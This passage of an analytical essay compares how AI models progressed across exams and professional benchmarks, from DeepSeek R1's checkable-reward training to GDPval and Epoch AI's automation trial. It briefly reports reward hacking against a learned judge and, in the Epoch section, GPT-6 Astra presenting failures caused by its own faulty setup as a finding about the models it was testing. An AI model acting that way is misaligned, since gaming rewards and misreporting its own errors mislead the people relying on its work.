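The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning before the program, and the text of the failed ones less likely. Nobody marks the individual steps, but useful habits, such as checking a result, become more common over many problems because they appear more often in successful attempts. During R1-Zero's training, words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

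If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method only works on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

This kind of training also needs a very large number of scored attempts. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million over 10,400 training steps. A teacher who spent five minutes on each essay would need more than 200 years of full-time work to mark that many.

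### Wei's argument

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* turns this need for easy scoring into a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. When a task meets his five conditions, which include fast checks that closely track real quality, a model can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much more capable at verifiable tasks than at others.

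How easily an answer can be checked depends partly on preparation. Running a program on good tests is a quicker way to check it than reading the code. Codeforces and another contest site, AtCoder, don't publish their full tests, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate new ones. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed known wrong solutions.

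DeepSeek's results support two of the conditions. The first is the speed of the check. R1 and the earlier V3 are built on the same pretrained model, but R1 scored far higher on Codeforces (a rating of 2029 against 1134) and only moderately higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues (49.2% solved against 42.0%). DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to slow tests, which kept it from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering. Both benchmarks involve programming and have automatic tests, so neither the subject nor the existence of a check explains the difference.

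The check must also measure real quality. For general requests, DeepSeek used a second model to predict which answers were more helpful, and rewarded R1 based on those predictions. When training went on too long with this reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek therefore used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

Wei also argues that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. This is weak evidence because there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare with. As Wei notes, such a benchmark would be unlikely to become popular.

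### Before and after o1

Automatic checking explains the order poorly before o1. Contest programming and competition mathematics were among the easiest subjects to check automatically in OpenAI's 2023 table, but they also had some of the lowest scores, while GPT-4 got over 90% on history questions that included essays.

An experiment by DeepSeek supports the weaker reading of the rule, in which verifiability matters only once developers use it in training. Without such evidence, that reading could look like an excuse made up afterwards. DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1, so its pretraining text could not include reasoning written by o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version and 9.3% for the much larger GPT-4o. Models from just before o1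 could thus already have improved a lot with this training. This is less certain for GPT-4 in 2023, since Qwen2-Math was built for mathematics.

The rule fits the results after o1 much better. Scores on Codeforces and the AIME rose fastest, while AP English results stayed low. Wei wrote in 2025, when these results were already known, so later results are a fairer test. Over the following year, AI systems beat every human finalist at AtCoder, while professors at Maryland's law school saw no noticeable improvement in exam answers.

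R1 allows a comparison within one model because its first stage of reinforcement learning used checkable problems and its last added the helpfulness reward. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 model picks the tested model's answers to open-ended requests over a reference model's.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| After the first stage | 74.0% | 55.8% |
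| Before the last stage | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| After the last stage | 79.8% | 87.6% |

Each training stage mostly improved the skills it newly rewarded. R1's Codeforces rating is an exception. It rose more in the last stage (283 points) than in the first (153), although the last stage still included programming problems. The AlpacaEval gain may overstate the improvement in writing, because one language model supplied the preferences for training and another judged the result.

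Olympiad proofs are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training because it is hard to check whether they are correct. Yet only months later, models from Google and OpenAI wrote proofs in ordinary language that earned gold-medal scores. Either the skills learned on problems with a final answer carry over to proofs, or developers found a good enough way to grade them.

### Physics, chemistry and biology in one format

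Contest problems and essays differ in many ways besides how easily they can be checked. GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, allows a cleaner comparison because every question is multiple choice and has an answer key. OpenAI reported accuracy by subject, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives the number of questions in each.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Share of mistakes removed |
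|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33 | 82% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 25 | 41% |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 8 | 20% |

GPT-4o scored almost the same in physics and biology, so its starting score can't explain why o1 gained so much more in physics than in biology. GPT-4o scored lower in chemistry, which left more room to improve, but o1 eliminated only half the share of mistakes there that it did in physics.

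The biology result is imprecise because the test had only 19 questions, which gives a score near 69% a standard error of about 11 points. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, GPT-4o got 12 biology questions right, o1-preview 14 and o1 13. In physics, with the same method, GPT-4o got 59 right and o1 got 81. If o1 had fixed the same share of GPT-4o's mistakes in biology as it did in physics, it would have gained five or six questions instead of one. That difference is large, but a few ambiguous questions could produce much of it. The contrast between physics and chemistry is more reliable.

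Ease of checking doesn't seem to explain why physics gained more than chemistry and biology, because an answer key makes all GPQA questions equally easy to check. The same goes for multiple-choice questions used in training. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that all the reasoning models it tested, including DeepSeek's R1, did more than 25% better in physics than in the other two subjects. R1's lead can't come from extra practice on physics questions, because only 16% of the 22,000 multiple-choice questions DeepSeek trained it on were in physics, compared with about 47% in chemistry and 31% in biology.

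Training on mathematics is a more likely source, since physics problems often require long calculations. R1's training included 26,000 mathematics problems.

The subjects also differ in how easily someone can check the steps of an argument, rather than its final answer. *Theoria* (2026) presents a system that certifies an answer only if it can break the reasoning into steps that a judge can check. In a trial on 65 GPQA Diamond questions, it certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Most of the answers it did not certify were correct. A model working on a physics problem may therefore have more chances to detect its own mistakes, but the trial was small and did not test this directly.

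The lag in chemistry was temporary. Interfaze's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard that ranks the company's own model first, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 93.0% in physics, 89.0% in chemistry and 80.0% in biology. If those figures are right, later models gained most in chemistry.

### Checkable training or longer reasoning

o1 differs from GPT-4o both in its training and in how much it writes before answering, and OpenAI's results don't separate the two. More computation alone clearly isn't enough. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's physics score from 59.5% to 68.6%, still 24 points below a single answer from o1. But GPT-4o started afresh each time, whereas a reasoning model can go back and correct an earlier step. Nor does more writing always help. In chemistry and biology, *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that longer answers were not more accurate.

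Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, come closer to separating the effects of training and length. They trained three copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated short solutions from a larger model, another imitated long ones, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning using only the final answers. They then tested all three on other subjects too, including programming (LiveCodeBench) and medicine (HeadQA).

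| Test | Before training | Short solutions | Long solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 16.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 48.7% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 23.5% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA | 37.6% | 35.0% | 34.8% | 40.2% |

On the AIME and GPQA, imitating long solutions worked almost as well as reinforcement learning. Long reasoning seems to produce the gain on these tests, however the model learns it. In programming, reinforcement learning helped, but imitation made the model worse. The imitation method also used checking, because it kept only solutions with the correct final answer. Automatic checks may matter most as an easy way to find good long reasoning, which a model can then learn by either method.

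### Gains in subjects without such training

Reasoning models also improved in subjects that were probably a small part of their reinforcement learning. o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects and did very well on the LSAT. DeepSeek was surprised to find that R1 beat V3 in the humanities and social sciences, and suggested that long reasoning helps a model understand the question.

Multiple-choice answers can be checked automatically whatever the subject, so law and history questions could be used for training. But DeepSeek lists its categories of reasoning problems as mathematics, programming, science and logic, so the improvement in law and history more likely carried over from other subjects.

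Experiments differ on how far such transfer goes. In Huan and colleagues' table, reinforcement learning on mathematics added 15 points on GPQA and 11 in programming, but fewer than 3 in medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. Training on mathematics and programming raised scores in both but hardly changed them on legal, medical and financial tasks.

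Other results conflict even within technical subjects. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports small gains in programming and science, and worse results on logic puzzles for larger models.

The starting model explains some of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse.

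Across 240 questions, the average number of different approaches the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. On one programming question, the original model used three approaches in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one all 16 times. Only about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the original model's attempts at the same question. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to change how often a model uses methods it already has. That helps on another subject if the favoured methods work there, and hurts if they replace better ones.

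Two further experiments fit this explanation. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small model on mathematics raised its score on a mathematics test by 25.7 points, and training it on logic puzzles instead raised the score by 24.2. The puzzles can't have taught it much mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability it already had. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, after training on other subjects. To improve at less familiar tasks, such as logic puzzles and questions about tables, they needed training on those tasks.

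Automatic checking and the amount of pretraining text are therefore partly complementary explanations. Pretraining supplies the methods and facts, and reinforcement learning with automatic checking makes the useful methods more reliable. This would explain why R1 improved on V3 much more on the Korean accountancy exam than on the lawyer exam.

Most of these experiments trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for a fairly short time. Transfer may be greater in the leading models, so the results are better evidence of which subjects benefit than of how much they benefit.

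### Written criteria as rewards

Since 2025, researchers have tried to extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no single right answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own list of written criteria. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Suppose a question about sudden chest pain has three criteria: the answer must advise emergency care (weight 1.0), should name other warning signs (0.7) and could use plain language (0.3). An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. An ordinary checkable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as passing all the tests.

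Gunjal and colleagues used such rewards to train a small model to give medical advice, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. In their most successful variant, the judge received the criteria but gave a single overall score.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall mark from the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
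| Criteria written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

Criteria and reference answers each added about 8 points, and combining them added 12. So the reward still works best when someone has already supplied a good answer, as with an answer key in mathematics. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge scores highly. On GPQA, which is graded against an answer key, a model trained with science criteria scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's overall marks.

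Written criteria are also useful where automatic checks exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of criteria-based methods, describes work in which combining rewards from written criteria and automatic checks beat using either alone. Other researchers use criteria to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer.

AP English graders already award separate marks for a thesis and for evidence and commentary, which seems to suit this approach. A language model can easily check whether an essay has a thesis, but judging whether the thesis is a defensible interpretation of the poem is much harder. A model in training could learn to write essays that merely look convincing to the model grading them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites several attempts to use reinforcement learning for creative writing, but none of the experiments described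 here measured whether such training improves literary analysis as judged by experienced human graders.

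## Does the form of the task explain the order?

In March 2023, GPT-4 scored poorly on both literary essays and contest programming, although only the programs are easy to grade automatically. Both tasks require the candidate to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list. If that explains the low scores, models should also do worse on written questions than on multiple-choice questions in the same subject.

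### The two halves of 15 AP exams

Advanced Placement exams have a multiple-choice section and a free-response section, so they allow a comparison of the two formats within each subject. OpenAI published GPT-4's percentage of the available marks on each section of 15 exams. The table shows the multiple-choice percentage minus the free-response percentage.

| Subject | Multiple choice | Free response | Gap in points |
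|---|---|---|---|
| Microeconomics | 90.0% | 45.0% | 45.0 |
| English Literature | 72.7% | 38.9% | 33.8 |
| Chemistry | 71.7% | 59.8% | 11.9 |
| Macroeconomics | 76.7% | 65.0% | 11.7 |
| Biology | 96.7% | 85.3% | 11.4 |
| Psychology | 95.0% | 85.7% | 9.3 |
| US Government | 89.1% | 82.4% | 6.7 |
| Calculus BC | 55.6% | 50.0% | 5.6 |
| World History | 94.5% | 90.9% | 3.6 |
| Environmental Science | 71.3% | 70.0% | 1.3 |
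| US History | 96.4% | 95.5% | 0.9 |
| English Language | 53.3% | 52.8% | 0.6 |
| Physics 2 | 68.9% | 70.5% | −1.6 |
| Statistics | 60.0% | 72.9% | −12.9 |
| Art History | 81.3% | 100.0% | −18.8 |
| Average | 78.2% | 71.0% | 7.2 |

GPT-4 did better on multiple choice in 12 of the 15 subjects. If the format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The average gap is 7 points and the median is 6.

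Guessing could produce a gap of that size without any special weakness in writing. Suppose GPT-4 knew the answers to 71% of the multiple-choice questions, the same as its average share of the free-response marks, and guessed blindly among four options on the rest. Its multiple-choice score would be

0.71 + 0.29 × 0.25 = 0.78,

or 78%, which is what it actually averaged. The two sections don't test exactly the same knowledge, so the close match is partly luck. Human candidates can guess too, so a gap of this kind would not lower GPT-4's rank among them.

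Essays don't explain the gap either. Outside contractors graded formal essays in six of the subjects: the two English exams, the two history exams, US Government and Art History. The gap averages between 4 and 5 points in those six, compared with 9 points in the other nine, where OpenAI graded the answers on technical content.

The gap varies so much between subjects that their order differs between the two sections. Microeconomics is fifth of 15 by multiple choice and fourteenth by free response, while Statistics rises from thirteenth to seventh. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.57, or 0.71 without Microeconomics. The top of the order changes less, with Biology, Psychology, US Government and the two history exams in the top six in both.

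Chance accounts for much of this reshuffling, because the free-response sections had only two to seven questions each. If each section consisted of about 20 independent marks, chance alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of 11 to 12 points, even if the format had the same effect on every exam. The actual standard deviation is 16 points, so chance could account for half the variance or more. But it is unlikely to explain the 45-point gap in Microeconomics.

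Some of the extreme gaps have more specific explanations. AP economics questions usually ask for graphs, and GPT-4 may have lost marks because it could only describe them in words. In Art History, the written descriptions that replaced the pictures helped GPT-4 only on the free-response questions. OpenAI also tuned its multiple-choice prompts, which probably widened the gap in most subjects.

How examiners weight each section also affects the order. GPT-4 earned a 5 in Microeconomics despite getting less than half of the written marks, because multiple choice counts for about two thirds of that exam. Its weighted total was about 75%. The same answers would have earned about 65% under the weights of English Literature, where essays count for 55%.

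### Whether people show the same gap

The format can change a model's rank among people only if it affects the model and the people differently. If students also score 7 points lower on free-response questions, GPT-4's percentile should be about the same on both sections. The College Board publishes average marks for individual essays in some years, but there seems to be no published set of human averages for both sections of these 15 exams.

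Law is better documented, and there written questions lower models' scores more than people's. On the bar exam, GPT-4 ranked much lower in the written half than in multiple choice, and Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored India's top law candidates only on multiple-choice papers. The raw gap between a model's written and multiple-choice scores may therefore understate the effect of format in some subjects and overstate it in others where people find writing just as hard.

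### Three levels of a finance qualification

Investment professionals can qualify as a Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) by passing three exams, each with a different format. Level I has standalone multiple-choice questions, and Level II has multiple-choice questions about case studies. Level III has both case-based multiple-choice questions and questions that require written answers. Every multiple-choice question has three options.

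*Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?* (2023) concluded that GPT-3.5 would probably fail CFA Levels I and II no matter how researchers prompted it. GPT-4 had a decent chance of passing both if the prompt included solved examples or told it to reason step by step. When the models reasoned step by step, their most common errors came from wrong or missing financial knowledge, which a change of format would not fix.

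In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and added Level III. They used 980 questions from eight mock exams. The Level I and II exams were official practice material, and the Level III exams came from a commercial publisher. The table shows their results with step-by-step prompts.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
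|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4% | 48.3% | 52.3% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4 | 80.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3% | 85.8% | 81.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8% | 89.8% | 74.2% | 79.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.9% | 86.4% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 92.6% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 92.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0% | 92.0% | 80.3% | 92.0% |

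The pass marks are estimates from earlier work. A pass required 70% overall at Level I and 60% at Level II, with a minimum in every topic. Level III required an average of 63% across its two parts.

GPT-4 passed the first two levels with these prompts but averaged 62.0% at Level III, one point below the pass mark. Its multiple-choice score was above the mark, but its written score was low enough to make it fail. GPT-4o passed with 67.8%. In a 2024 study with different mock exams, however, GPT-4o scored only 46.2% on the written part, which would have been a clear failure. The first models to pass Level III, which includes written answers, were therefore either GPT-4o or the reasoning models that followed.

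The gap between the two parts of Level III shrank over time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o averaged 6 points higher on multiple choice, close to the average gap on the AP exams. The six later models, which Patel and colleagues all class as reasoning models, scored about the same on both parts.

The grading method makes the later result less certain. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the written answers using a reference answer and a rubric, and Patel and colleagues warn that such graders tend to favor longer answers. Their scores may reflect this bias, since telling the six reasoning models to think step by step raised their written scores by about 4 points on average but their multiple-choice scores by less than half a point. When the same models answered directly, they still scored 3 to 4 points higher on multiple choice than on written answers. No qualified analysts checked the grading.

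Level III is also harder for reasons other than writing. The reasoning models scored an average of 11 points lower on its multiple-choice cases than on those of Level II. The two sets of questions came from different publishers, which may explain some of the drop. Someone who compared only whole levels would have attributed all of it to the written answers.

The ranking of topics changed even where the question format stayed the same. On the multiple-choice questions of Levels I and II combined, GPT-4 got 29% of the ethics questions wrong and 21% of the others. The reasoning models got 15% and 4% wrong, which is about half of GPT-4's error rate in ethics and about a fifth of it elsewhere. Ethics therefore became a much more distinct weakness. Both kinds of question offer three options and have an answer key, so the likely cause is their content. Many ethics questions depend on how a professional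 rule applies to particular facts. In one example, GPT-5 named plausible rules but found a violation where there was none according to the answer key.

### Recognising an entry and writing one

In accounting, a model's score can vary widely with the form of the task. A tester quoted in Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* says that a model can score 92% at choosing the right account for a bank charge but only 30% to 40% when it has to write a complete journal entry. A journal entry records a transaction as debits and credits that must balance.

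A program can check both a journal entry and the identification of an account, so verifiability doesn't explain the difference. To write a correct journal entry, the model has to supply several parts itself and get them all right. The tester also blamed training data that contains little detail about accounting standards and workflows. Writing an entry takes more accounting knowledge than recognising an account, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form.

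### GDPval

Complete pieces of professional work are further from multiple choice than any exam essay. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of the same name, which tests models on such work in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. A model reaches the expert level when these graders prefer its work about as often as the expert's.

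In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in the quality of their finished work. A year earlier, o1 had outscored people with PhDs on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The two comparisons involve different subjects and different experts, but the dates suggest that models reached expert scores on hard multiple-choice questions well before they could match experts at producing finished work.

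GDPval scores rose roughly in a straight line, without a sudden jump like the one on Codeforces in 2024. More reasoning, more background information and better supporting software all improved scores, so part of the shortfall came from how people set up the work. Ambiguous instructions may also have contributed. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark of professional work, expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's 220 public tasks as well specified. In a real job, someone with an unclear assignment can ask what the client wants.

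### Twelve accountants and a month-end close

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a comparison of language models with professional accountants by Mercor, a company that makes AI benchmarks and sells data. Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years of experience. They worked through four scenarios in which a company closes its books at the end of a month. In each one, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

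The accountants averaged about 37%. Their scores on individual scenarios ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

Once models could do these tasks at all, their scores rose very quickly. GPT-4o, which had passed the first two CFA levels, scored close to zero. OpenAI's o3 overtook the average accountant in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. About 18 months after o3's result, several models scored at or near 100%.

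The human average was low partly because experts had originally written the tasks to make models fail, adding requirements that were realistic but easy to miss. Overlooking one number could ruin most of the result. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Barton says the tasks happened to test what models do best, such as searching files and following detailed instructions, and left out work such as talking to clients. The study shows that models are better at this kind of structured task, but it did not test whether they are better accountants overall.

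### Agents' Last Exam

Results from *Agents' Last Exam* (June 2026) give almost the opposite impression. This benchmark tests AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks over many steps. More than 250 industry experts helped develop its more than 1,000 tasks, which cover 55 fields of non-physical work and have outcomes that graders can verify. On the hardest tier, agents fully completed less than 1% of tasks on average.

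That result counts against a simple version of the verifiability explanation, because the models failed on tasks with checkable outcomes. Long tasks may be hard even with a reliable check at the end, and reinforcement learning would have few successes to reward on them.

However, the figure is weaker evidence about the leading models than it seems. It covers only the hardest tier and averages results across many combinations of models and supporting software, so the best combination may have done considerably better. It also predates several new models. OpenAI reports that one of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while spending about 40 minutes on each task. Models can therefore complete many tasks with a large number of steps.

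### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. For each task, the staff listed what they would expect of a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those requirements on average.

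Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so even a score of 65% was a failure. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's chart style to follow, but the chart it produced was too crowded to read easily.

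Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. The length of a task and whether it involves writing do not fully explain this difference. A data analysis can be clearly defined even if it takes many steps, whereas the requirements for a small task, such as making a chart in the house style, can be hard to write down.

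A second round in November had a similar outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% for the quality of its finished work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Two Claude models analyzed a data centre at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important results.

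Epoch is a single employer, and its staff both set the standard and graded the work. It also removed a simple chart task from the collection because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, models will always fail most of the tasks that remain.

### Why the work benchmarks disagree

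Results on these tests range from perfect scores and near-expert quality to two thirds of the requirements met and almost no tasks completed. The tests were run on different models, but their different scoring rules could produce much of this variation even if a single model took them all.

If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p, the model will meet a fraction p of them on average and all ten with probability p¹⁰.

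| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of requirements met | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A model at 65% would score about as well as GPT-6 Astra did in Epoch's test, with a completion rate not far from the one on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam. Real mistakes are not independent, so the calculation only illustrates the effect. It may also help explain why accounting scores could rise so suddenly. When one mistake can spoil the whole result, raising reliability on each step from 90% to 99% makes a much larger difference to the final score. The same reasoning applies to contest programs, which have to pass every test.

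The sources also disagree because they define human level differently. GDPval compares each result with an expert's work, and Mercor measured what accountants could do under the same conditions. Epoch uses its own expectations of an employee rather than a measured human score. A completion rate below 1% on Agents' Last Exam doesn't show how far the models are below people, because that depends on how many of the tasks a professional could finish under the same rules. Mercor's accountants averaged only 37% on tasks from their own profession.

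The choice of fields also affects the results. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy and Agents' Last Exam for using an official list of occupations. They argue that a benchmark should concentrate on the fields where the strongest models will matter most. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law, and leaves out industries such as government and real estate. This selection is reasonable for comparing expensive models with one another, but less useful for working out which occupations models reached first, because it excludes many of the occupations they might reach late.

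### A uniform shift or a different order

If format lowered every subject's score by about the same amount, models would reach human-level scores later on written exams, but the order of the subjects would stay the same. The typical gap between formats, 6 or 7 points on the AP exams and on Level III of the CFA exam before reasoning models, fits this pattern. A gap of that size affects whether a model reaches a human-level score only when the model is already close to it, as GPT-4 was on CFA Level III.

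The larger effects differ by subject and do change the order. In law, models place well below where their multiple-choice scores suggest when they take the written papers. In American history, GPT-4 did almost as well on the written questions as on multiple choice. No single correction fits all free-response questions, because they involve too many kinds of work. A history essay with separate marks for a thesis and evidence may be more like a multiple-choice paper than like a literary essay, because the requirements are clear in advance.

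Format also can't explain why GPT-4 did poorly on multiple-choice questions in some subjects. Its scores on the 15 multiple-choice sections ranged from 53% to 97%, a spread about six times the average gap between formats. On the AMC 10, which is entirely multiple choice, it did no better than guessing.

The simple prediction that models would reach human level last on the most demanding forms of task failed after 2024. Models now match the best human contestants in contest programming, which is one of those forms, but have improved more slowly on written law exams and Epoch's research tasks. The demanding form probably helped keep contest scores low in 2023, but they rose quickly once training rewarded complete, correct solutions.

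By 2026, how clearly someone can state a task's requirements seems to matter more than whether the model has to write. Models now perfectly complete the accounting scenarios, which were long but had definite answers. Epoch's chart task was short, but nobody had written down everything that makes a chart clear. Programming now shows the same split. GPT-6 Astra solved every problem from three years of informatics olympiads, while Kan and colleagues rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx but call it bad at software engineering.
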